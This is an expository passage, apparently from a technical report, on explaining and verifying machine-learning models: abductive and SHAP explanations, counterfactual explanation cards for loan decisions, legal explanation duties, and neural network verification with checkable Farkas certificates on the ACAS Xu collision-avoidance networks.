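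3. A solver searches for an input that satisfies all these formulas. Such an input is a counterexample. If none exists, the formulas are unsatisfiable and the proposed set is sufficient.
4. The software starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. If removing a feature allows a counterexample, the feature stays in the explanation.

Many solvers can write out a proof that no counterexample exists, and a much simpler program can check it. Together, the explanation and the proof form a certificate. Necula proposed the same division of labour for programs. Anyone relying on the certificate must also trust the translation of the model and the range of values that each feature may take.

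One could also certify that the SHAP score for membership is exactly 0, and a checker would rightly accept the certificate. Even when proved, this statement about averages would leave the borrower with a false belief about her surcharge. The abductive explanation is better for her because it gives her a proved statement she can use.

### The reply that SHAP answers another question

A defender of SHAP could say that the scores are meant to measure average contribution, not to show which features fix an output. By that measure, 1/4 and 0 are correct. Over all borrowers, learning about a missed payment raises the expected surcharge.

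Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the general case for judging a method by the question it targets. They distinguish several meanings of "this feature does not matter", including that the model ignores it, that it adds no information to the other features, and that intervening on it has no effect. A feature can be unimportant in one sense but not in another. For example, suppose one measurement influences a second, which influences a third, which influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing to the prediction, but it still gets a positive Shapley score because it helps predict the outcome when the other two are missing. *MinShap* (2026) uses the same chain to argue that Shapley scores are a poor guide to which features a model could do without.

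This reply defends the arithmetic but doesn't support the way people usually read the scores. Raskutti and colleagues themselves point out that the guarantee holds in only one direction. A feature that contributes nothing to any set must score 0, but a feature that scores 0 may have contributions that cancel. They add that nobody has shown such cancellation to be common in practice. A developer who wants to know what a model relies on across a population may reasonably use averages, but a borrower who asks about her own surcharge wants to know what would change it.

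Even the question about averages has several versions, because there are different ways to treat a missing feature. One is to fill it in from a fixed reference case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral reference rarely exists for tabular data and that the choice can fundamentally alter the scores. The surcharge model shows how much. The scores for membership and the missed payment are

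- 1/2 and 1, if the reference is a borrower outside the scheme with no missed payment;
- −1/2 and 0, if the reference is a borrower outside the scheme with a missed payment;
- 0 and 0, if the reference is a borrower in the scheme with no missed payment.

When the reference is someone outside the scheme who has missed a payment, the scores are useful to the borrower because they show that membership saved her half a point. But a lender that is allowed to choose the reference can choose one that hides this.

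### Corrected scores

The critics have changed their view of Shapley values. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argued for keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the averages that SHAP feeds into it. In the corrected version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the set of features *S* is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise.

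In the surcharge model, *v*(∅) and *v*({2}) are now 0, while *v*({1}) and *v*({1,2}) are 1. Membership gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, and the missed payment gets 0. In the loan with three conditions, high debt gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, because debt is part of both abductive explanations. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The correction has drawbacks. Corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They are also harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but computing corrected scores is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The researchers' tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores by sampling joining orders. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency on only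 a sample of inputs, which proves nothing about the model as a whole.

In the 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues ran ordinary SHAP on every input of six small decision trees. It ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. The trees came from earlier critiques written to show this problem, so the rate may not reflect how often SHAP misleads in practice.

The 2026 paper measures how well SHAP and nuSHAP agree on the most important features, on a scale from 0 to 1, across ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digit images. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation". That is too strong, because the average agreement was 0.84 on the small iris dataset, although it was below 0.2 on several larger ones and 0 on the digits. Since SHAP was compared with the researchers' own score, these figures show that the choice of question can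 change which features rank as most important on real data, but not how many people a SHAP score would mislead.

### What abductive explanations cost

How hard it is to find an abductive explanation depends on the model. A linear model is the easiest case because its score is a sum, so one can calculate separately how far each feature could push the total towards a different decision. Fixing features in order, starting with the one that could push the total furthest, gives the smallest possible explanation. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) report in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* that this takes log-linear time, about as long as sorting the features.

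Finding one abductive explanation is also fast for a decision tree, but it is hard for random forests and neural networks, and finding the smallest one is harder still. Koriche and colleagues place the problem of finding the smallest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The software has to search for a small set of features and, for each candidate set, search again for a counterexample.

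A proved explanation may also be too long to read. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting ones. In their example, an abductive explanation for an approved loan fixes six features: the age of the account, citizenship, income, the debt ratio, credit history and time in work.

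Explanations that fix exact values can also be too narrow. A rule for patients who are 56 years old and 180 cm tall applies to very few people. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) widen the values to ranges, such as ages 50 to 60, while keeping the proof valid. One of their two methods covered up to 72.6% more cases than the other but took 55.7% more computing time.

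Another limitation is that an abductive explanation guarantees the same decision for everyone it covers, but the model may be nearly certain about one applicant and almost undecided about another. Chagas and colleagues add a minimum confidence to the property that the solver must prove, which makes the explanations slightly longer.

The amount of computation matters most for neural networks. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain image classifiers using network verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of neural networks. Testing pixels one at a time is slow, and the results can't simply be combined, because changing two pixels together may alter the decision even if changing either one alone does not. FAME instead calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels. If that limit is too small to change the decision, FAME drops the whole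 group from the explanation.

The researchers compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier tool, on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The combined method starts with FAME and finishes with VERIX+. The figures are averages over images that were not already safe from small changes.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
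| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The guarantee is also weaker than the definition above, because it covers only slight changes to the other pixels, at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. An explanation of 224 pixels out of 784 is useless as a list, though a person could look at it as a picture.

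The largest network in the study, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional and two linear layers and classifies images of 1,024 pixels. VERIX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre processor and showed that 476 pixels, on average, could vary slightly without affecting the decision, which left more than half the image in the explanation. The full method includes an extra step that should increase that number, but the paper reports an average of only 241 pixels for it, so the true size of these explanations is unclear.

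### Shorter explanations that allow some exceptions

One way to make explanations readable is to accept a small risk of error. A probabilistic explanation is a set *S* of at most *k* features that minimises the *relevance error*, the probability that another applicant who matches on *S* gets a different decision:

minimise P[ *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ], with |*S*| ≤ *k*

In Koriche and colleagues' loan example, an income of at least the stated level and a debt ratio of at most 30% might replace the original six conditions. If the relevance error is 0.02, 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions get a different decision. This guarantee is statistical and depends on which population the probability refers to.

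Such explanations are easier to read, but finding them is no easier. For neural networks, finding one is NP^PP-hard, because the software has to search for a set and also, in effect, count how many inputs give a different output. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the error of a short linear formula on inputs near the applicant's, which is more tractable. Unlike LIME's, their formula must exactly match the model's output for the applicant herself. They prove that its relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^*k* times the error they minimise, where *k* is the number of features and a larger σ means that the inputs lie closer to hers. For two features, the factor is 4 if σ is 0 and about 1.1 if σ is 3.

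The formula also gives the direction and size of each feature's effect, which a set of features alone does not. For a borrower who pays 8% interest, it might show that her low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and her short credit history raised it by 11.

### Hiding a biased model

A lender with something to hide might also build a model to deceive the explanation method. Slack and colleagues showed that this was possible in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real applicant. The researchers built models that recognised such inputs and used a harmless feature to decide them, but used race or another sensitive attribute to decide about real people. The explanations then tended to show the harmless feature.

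A year earlier, in *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues had shown how explaining a model with a simpler one can mislead. They searched for short lists of rules that agreed closely with an unfair model but looked fair. A company could present such a list as an explanation of its model, and the close agreement would make the deception more convincing.

Laberge and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can manipulate SHAP scores without changing the model, by biasing the sample of people over which SHAP takes its averages. In the surcharge model, raising the share of scheme members in the sample from 50% to 90% lowers the score for the missed payment from 0.25 to 0.05. Researchers including Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) have proposed ways to detect such manipulation, but Fernandes and Rocha (2026) still list it as a weakness of LIME and similar methods.

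The attack on artificial inputs does not work against a proved abductive explanation, because the proof covers all inputs, including any the model treats differently. If changing an applicant's race alone would reverse her refusal, then {race} is a contrastive explanation, and every abductive explanation must include race. The lender would still need an attestation that the model in the proof is the one in use.

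The lender can also choose among true explanations. Suppose the bank with three conditions counted foreign nationality against applicants instead of a short credit history. An applicant with high debt, no guarantor and foreign nationality has two abductive explanations, and the bank could send her the one that mentions only her debt and the missing guarantor. The proof would be valid, but she would never learn that nationality plays a part. The bank would also refuse a foreign applicant with high debt who had a guarantor. To detect this, an auditor would have to ask for every abductive explanation of her refusal, or for a proof that nationality occurs in none of them.

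## A refused loan and advice on how to reverse it

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented loan applicant to show how correct advice can mislead. An automated system refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has a bank balance of $4,000. The bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000 and apply again. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the bank has told her only how its model would treat a 32-year-old with $14,000 who earns $50,000, and she will be older and earning more when she reapplies.

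### Counterfactual explanations

The bank's advice is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions. They define one as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have accepted her if she had earned £45,000.

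Ideally the change is as small as possible. But the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving her several different counterfactuals. They wanted these to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works. In 2017 they believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals as something companies could offer anyway. The Court of Justice has since found such a right in CK's case and suggested a similar kind of explanation.

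A counterfactual can identify a change that works when a local linear formula, like those LIME produces, does not. Wachter and colleagues give an example with one variable, in which someone wants to lower a score to −10. One linear approximation predicts that setting the variable to −2.5 would achieve this, but the true score there is 91.5. The counterfactual sets the variable to 2.15, which works.

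They also explain why the advice might fail later. The lender may replace its model before the applicant returns, so they suggest "freezing" the model for her or promising by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. Her efforts to follow the advice may also change other features, for example if she changes career to earn more.

### Three assumptions in the applicant's plan

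Günther and colleagues identify three things the applicant is likely to assume. Let *f*(*z*) be the model's score for input *z*, and suppose the bank approves the loan if the score is at least *t*. Let *x* be the applicant's data and *c* the counterfactual.

- More savings will also work (monotonicity). Formally, *f*(*c* + λ*e*) ≥ *t* for every λ ≥ 0, where *e* adds one dollar to the balance and changes nothing else.
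- The advice survives changes in her other features (stability of the counterfactual). There are limits *l* < *c* < *u*, one pair for each feature, such that *f*(*z*) ≥ *t* for every *z* between them. The limits may be infinite.
- The same advice works for similar people (stability around the input). There are limits *l* < *x* < *u* such that *f*(*z*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*z* + (*c* − *x*)) for every *z* between them. In other words, the bank refuses all these people now and would approve each of them after the same change.

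Suppose the model approves applicants under 34 with balances between $13,000 and $15,000, and refuses everyone else. The advice is correct, because the bank would have approved her today with a balance of $14,000. But it would refuse her with $16,000. It would also refuse her once she turns 34, whatever her balance, so her plan fails even though she follows the bank's advice. A 32-year-old with $2,500 who also saves $10,000 would be refused because her balance would be only $12,500.

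This model still meets the formal definitions of both kinds of stability. For anyone under 34, the counterfactual holds at balances between $13,000 and $15,000, and the same advice works if their current balance is between $3,000 and $5,000. The definitions require only that some region exists, so the applicant needs to know how large it is.

A trained model can contain similar pockets, even though no bank would write such a rule. Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, on the same US census data to predict whether people have high incomes. They plotted how the forest's predictions varied around one person and a counterfactual that included longer working hours. Increasing the hours beyond the suggested number turned the prediction negative again.

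### How to build an explanation card

An *explanation card* supplements an explanation with a plain statement of what does and does not follow from it. Günther and colleagues build one for a counterfactual about a decision tree as follows.

1. A search program finds a counterfactual.
2. Software follows the counterfactual's path through the tree. Each branch adds a condition, such as "savings above 100", and together the conditions define a box of inputs that all end at the same approving leaf. This box is the region of stability.
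3. The software shifts the box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that lies inside the applicant's own refusing leaf. The bank refuses everyone in this second region, and the same change would help them all.
4. A text template turns the limits of both regions into sentences.

Their main example uses the South German Credit dataset, whose amounts are in Deutsche Marks (DM). The system has refused an applicant because she has no savings, and it advises her to open a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, this advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but changes in other features, such as her job or number of dependents, may alter the decision. The card also shows that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings,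 receive the same refusal and advice.

The applicant probably wouldn't have guessed the condition about the checking account, but she still doesn't know which changes of job would matter. Age appears on the card only in the sentence about similar applicants, so she can't tell whether the advice will still hold after her next birthday, which was the problem with the 32-year-old's plan. The card doesn't cover a change of model either.

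The region is also smaller than it could be, because it comes from a single leaf. If she opens a checking account, she may reach another leaf that also leads to approval. The card guarantees approval inside the region, but outside it she could be either approved or refused.

A second card, for a tree that predicts income, shows a failure of monotonicity. The person would get a favourable prediction with a master's degree and a 32-hour week. Longer hours would give the same result, but the card does not guarantee it for anyone with education beyond a master's degree.

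Günther and colleagues compute these regions only for single decision trees. For a forest or a neural network, this would require proving that the model approves every input in a proposed box. Solvers and network verifiers do a similar search for counterexamples when they prove abductive explanations, and the search takes more computation as the model grows. Günther and colleagues leave testing the cards on users to future work, but they cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that people understand counterfactuals more easily when they are presented as regions.

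The statement behind a card is a good candidate for a certificate. If the model is a decision tree, a checker only has to confirm that the limits on the card lead to an approving leaf. The published cards contain no certificate, so an applicant would have to trust the bank or an authority that had checked the tree.

### A card for SHAP scores

The second kind of card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP score for his age is −0.22. Software can plot this score against age for many patients. If the scores rise with age, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

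A trend in a feature's scores among similar people doesn't show how changing that feature would affect one person's prediction. In one example, the scores for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, but the model's prediction for the patient fell when the researchers increased only his age. The prediction depends on all the features' scores, and a change in age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

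The plot shows the true effect of age if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. Most models are not additive, but some are nearly additive among similar patients. Suppose that, within a region, the variance in each feature's SHAP score that the feature itself does not explain is at most ε on average. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model then approximates the original there with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

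The card shows the scores of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, with a fitted line. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies each neighbour's age. If the dotted lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. This warning is useful but weaker than the guarantee for the decision tree, because the software tests only the patients in the sample, and another patient in the same region might fall outside the lines.

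Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act, though the act does not require them. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give its professional users the information they need to interpret the output. A bank could use the provider's card to write the explanation that an applicant can demand under Article 86. The provider would have to supply software that makes cards, because instructions delivered with the system cannot describe decisions it has not yet made. The Article 13 duty applies to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, eight months later than to Annex III systems. How much cards help will depend largely on the technical standards that European bodies are drafting, since a provider that follows them is presumed to comply.

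### When a correct explanation carries no information

The cards respond to an earlier theoretical result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person can conclude with certainty from an explanation. If the applicant knows only that the bank's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, the decision lets her exclude every model in the class that would have given her a different result. The remaining models form the set *F*(predict). The explanation may let her exclude more, which leaves the set *F*(explain).

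Now draw a random sample *S* of other people and list every pattern of predictions that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it shortens this list:

P[ *F*(explain) on *S* ⊊ *F*(predict) on *S* ] > 0

For example, suppose the applicant knows that the model uses only the balance and has a single cutoff, with approval on one side and refusal on the other. From her refusal at $4,000 alone, she can't tell whether the model would approve someone with $20,000. Once she learns from the counterfactual that the model approves a balance of $14,000, she can infer that the cutoff lies between $4,000 and $14,000, and that the model approves everyone above $14,000.

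This conclusion no longer follows if the tree may make any number of cuts. The approval at $14,000 could then apply only in a tiny region around the counterfactual. For any list of other people, none of whom exactly matches the counterfactual, and any set of decisions about them, some tree produces those decisions and is consistent with everything the bank has told her.

| What the applicant receives | What she knows about the model | Informative? |
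|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual | It is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | No |
| A counterfactual | It is a tree of limited depth | Yes |
| A counterfactual and its score | Its score cannot change faster than a known rate | Yes |
| The closest counterfactual | It is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | Yes |
| A counterfactual and its region of stability | It is any continuous function | Yes |

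To illustrate the third row, suppose approval requires 600 points, the counterfactual scores 620, and the score changes by at most 1 point for every $100 change in the balance. Any balance within $2,000 of $14,000 is then guaranteed approval if the other features stay the same.

The closest counterfactual tells the applicant that the model refuses everyone nearer to her than it is, but this doesn't help with her plan because it gives no information about balances above $14,000. Monotonicity in one feature isn't enough either, because it guarantees approval only along a single line of inputs, and a random person will almost never lie exactly on that line.

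SHAP scores are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, but informative when the depth is limited. The researchers prove that the combinations of method and model class that fail with one explanation also fail with any finite number of explanations.

The standard is demanding because the theorem covers only conclusions that are certain. An applicant may have good reason to think that her bank's model is fairly smooth, but the researchers leave conclusions that are only probable to future work. They also describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and even a region one cent wide would count as informative.

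"Necessary" may be too strong. The definition excludes single points because a randomly chosen person would never land on one, but the applicant can aim for one. If the bank recorded $4,000 by mistake and she really had $14,000, the counterfactual shows that the mistake caused the refusal. If she really had $17,000, the bank could run the model again with the right figure.

For the duty in CK's case, a bare counterfactual can help someone contest a decision based on wrong data, but it is a poor basis for advice about the future unless the company also discloses a region or a limit on the model's complexity. The contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues suggested would also solve the problem, because the bank would have to approve the applicant whatever its model did.

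### The closest counterfactual can be hard to find

The closest counterfactual is informative for any model, but commonly used search programs are not guaranteed to find it. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews how hard the search is. It is fast for single decision trees, perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold), and models in which each feature pushes the score in only one direction. It is NP-hard for standard neural networks and ensembles of trees. For neural networks, finding a counterfactual that remains valid under a given range of changes to the model is also NP-hard.

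Accepting a near-optimal answer does not remove the difficulty. Artelt and colleagues study a formula of Wachter and colleagues that adds the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output to a weighted cost of the change:

minimise ( *f*(*x* + δ) − *y* )² + λ × cost(δ)

Here δ is the change, *y* is the desired output, and λ sets the weight of the cost. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^*p*(*n*) of the minimum, where *n* is the size of the model and *p* is any polynomial. This holds for neural networks with just one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and models that compare an applicant with stored examples.

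These are worst-case results for features with two possible values. Artelt and colleagues point out that heuristic searches often produce useful counterfactuals anyway, and that researchers know much less about continuous features such as income.

A legal duty to state the smallest change that would reverse a refusal could therefore be impractical for some models. A duty to state some change that would reverse it is much easier to meet, because a lender can always point to a customer it has approved, although that customer may be very different from the applicant. It is also easier to check, because running the model once confirms that a change would reverse the decision, while confirming that the change is the smallest requires a proof that the model would refuse everyone closer to the applicant. If lawmakers considered the smallest change essential in some field, they might have to restrict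 the kinds of model that companies use there.

### Why a short substitute must err somewhere

A company might instead explain its whole model with a simpler one. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any substitute much simpler than the model must differ from it for at least one input. Rao measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function, called its Kolmogorov complexity and written *K*. For a model *f*, a substitute *g* and a fixed constant *C*,

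if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *C*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for some input *x*

*g* must differ from *f* on at least one input. Otherwise, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *f* would be less complex than supposed.

If a bank applies the 43% rule with a thousand exceptions for particular employers, and no pattern shortens the list, then the sentence "We do not lend above 43%" is wrong for some applicants. The theorem does not establish how many or which ones, so the sentence could be wrong once in a million cases or in half of them.

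Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible error. This is convincing only if "negligible" refers to the worst case. When a model answers yes or no, a substitute that gives even one wrong answer has the largest possible worst-case error, even if it is right for nearly everyone. A regulator could reasonably accept a small average error, and Rao lists tolerating some error as a possible policy.

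Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contradict itself by requiring both accuracy and outputs that users can interpret. But the theorem is about explanations that replace the model for every input, which Article 13, Article 86 and the GDPR's right to an explanation do not require. A sentence about one applicant, or about inputs close to hers, can be short and true even if the model is enormous, and a card for a decision tree consists of such sentences.

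Rao's treatment of local explanations supports the same conclusion. An explanation of a given length can be at least as accurate in one neighbourhood as over all inputs, because it has less to cover. Rao also claims that the necessary length grows only logarithmically with the neighbourhood's size. The proof works for neighbourhoods so small that one constant value is accurate enough. For larger ones, it divides the neighbourhood into cells but does not count the space needed to store a value for each cell, so the logarithmic bound remains unproved.

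The theorem matters more for the global weights that courts in Amsterdam and Austria accepted. If a company presents a short list of weights as a complete account of a complex model, that account is false for at least one person.

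## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a property of a trained network

A short explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some input, but a proof can show that the model has one chosen property for every input in a region. Network verifiers, the programs that FAME used to explain image classifiers, search for such proofs. One of their standard test cases is a set of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft.

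### The ACAS Xu networks and the first proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for many situations and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes. To fit the system onto smaller hardware, researchers trained 45 neural networks, totalling about three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

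A network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: do nothing ("clear of conflict"), or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

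Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Three of them are:

- If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.
- Under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score.
- If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

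The Reluplex verifier proved many of these properties and found inputs that violated others. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The ACAS Xu part of the competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

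The competition also covers larger networks. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, did on four sets of questions.

| Task | Inputs that can vary | Parameters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Generating images of a vehicle at a given distance | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
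| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

How hard a question is depends on more than the number of parameters. The image generators are by far the largest of these networks, but only five inputs vary. The questions about photographs are also harder than average, because the team that proposed them left out any that a basic method could answer.

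### A proof for a network with two units

The method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to verify by hand:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

As *x* goes from 0 to 3, *y* rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The property to prove is that *y* is below 1.1 for every *x* from 0 to 3. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many values of *x* to try.

The verifier first writes down the network and the opposite of the property. Let *a* be the output of the first unit and *b* the output of the second, so that *y* = *a* − *b*. The opposite of the property is then *a* − *b* ≥ 1.1, or 10*b* − 10*a* ≤ −11 in whole numbers. Any *x*, *a* and *b* that satisfy this inequality and the network's equations make *x* a counterexample. If none exist, the property holds.

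Next, the verifier splits each unit into its two linear cases:

- The first unit is either inactive, with *x* ≤ 0 and *a* = 0, or active, with *x* ≥ 0 and *a* = *x*.
- The second unit is either inactive, with *x* ≤ 1 and *b* = 0, or active, with *x* ≥ 1 and *b* = *x* − 1.

Once the verifier has chosen a case for each unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain. To show that they have no solution, it can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add the results. If the left side cancels to zero and the right side is negative, the result is a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, so no numbers can satisfy all the inequalities. The list of multipliers is called a *Farkas certificate*. Farkas's lemma guarantees that one exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

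| Case | Multipliers and inequalities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First unit inactive | 10 × (*a* ≤ 0), 10 × (−*b* ≤ 0), 1 × (10*b* − 10*a* ≤ −11) | 0 ≤ −11 |
| First unit active, second inactive | 10 × (*a* − *x* ≤ 0), 10 × (*x* ≤ 1), 10 × (−*b* ≤ 0), 1 × (10*b* − 10*a* ≤ −11) | 0 ≤ −1 |
| Both units active | 10 × (*a* − *x* ≤ 0), 10 × (*x* − *b* ≤ 1), 1 × (10*b* − 10*a* ≤ −11) | 0 ≤ −1 |

The first row needs no second split because a ReLU unit's output is never negative, so −*b* ≤ 0 holds in either case.

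The method also shows when a property is false. If the claim were that *y* stays below 0.9, the last inequality would become 10*b* − 10*a* ≤ −9. The same multipliers would then give 0 ≤ 1 in the third row, which is not a contradiction. The verifier would instead find a solution, such as *x* = 2, where *y* is 1.

### How a checker confirms it

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out three tests for a Farkas certificate:

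1. No multiplier is negative.
2. The left sides, multiplied and added, cancel to 0.
3. The right sides, multiplied and added, give a negative number.

The checker uses exact fractions for these tests, so it makes no rounding errors. If the inequalities have *d* variables, some certificate uses at most *d* + 1 multipliers. The second row of the table has three variables and uses the maximum of four multipliers.

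The checker must also confirm that each row uses only inequalities that hold in its case, and that the cases together cover every input. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) treats the whole proof as a tree in which each split divides a question into smaller ones. If the smaller questions cover the original and each has a valid certificate, the original has no counterexample.

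With 300 units, an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of them by working out limits on each unit's input. In the small example, *x* is never negative, so *a* = *x* always holds. The output of a ReLU unit is never below its input, so *x* − *b* ≤ 1 holds whether or not the second unit is active. The third row therefore refutes the opposite of the property for every *x* from 0 to 3, so the verifier does not have to split the problem into cases.

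The ranges of *a* (0 to 3) and *b* (0 to 2) are not enough on their own, because they allow *y* to be as high as 3. Tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate linear limits like those in the third row, which account for how the units depend on *x*, and split only where the limits are too loose.

### Verifiers make mistakes

Anyone can confirm that a property fails by running the network on the counterexample. But when a verifier reports that a property holds and supplies no certificate, its user has to trust a large program.

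That trust is not always justified. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-place tool gave 94, and the eleventh-place tool gave 58. A tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

These counts can miss errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they mark "the property holds" as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One set of questions therefore contains counterexamples that its designers planted and made hard to find.

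Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI system Claude Code to create the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers in the main part of the competition, but that doesn't show that its code is correct. The organisers would like to require tools to supply checkable proofs, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

### Making the proofs smaller

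Few verifiers supply proofs, partly because the proofs are large. While it searches, a verifier records many intermediate results, called lemmas. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, the verifier can derive that its input is also at most 5. Each lemma needs its own certificate, and many lemmas turn out to be useless.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes software that removes useless lemmas in two steps. It first works backwards from each final contradiction and keeps only the lemmas that the contradiction depends on, directly or through other lemmas. It then looks for contradictions that would still hold with looser limits. In the first row of the table above, the sum is 0 ≤ −11. If the limit were only *a* ≤ 1, the sum would be 0 ≤ −1, which is still impossible. The software could therefore delete a lemma that lowered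 the limit on *a* from 1 to 0.

Across six sets of questions, the best version of the method cut the average size of proofs by 37% to 82% and the average time to check them by 30% to 88%, but it made verification itself 7% to 20% slower. For ACAS Xu, one version reduced the average proof from about 302,000 certificates to 53,000 and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8.

Smaller proofs also allowed the verifier to answer more questions. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of five hours per question, the original program answered 123 of 180 questions about ACAS Xu and ran out of memory on the other 57. With only the first step of the method, it answered 151 and never ran out of memory, though the other 29 reached the time limit. The fastest tools in the competition answered every question on a very similar list in under two minutes each. Those tools could use graphics processors,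 while Isac and colleagues used a single ordinary processor. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much producing proofs slows a verifier, but it still suggests that anyone who wants a certificate must currently accept a slower one.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

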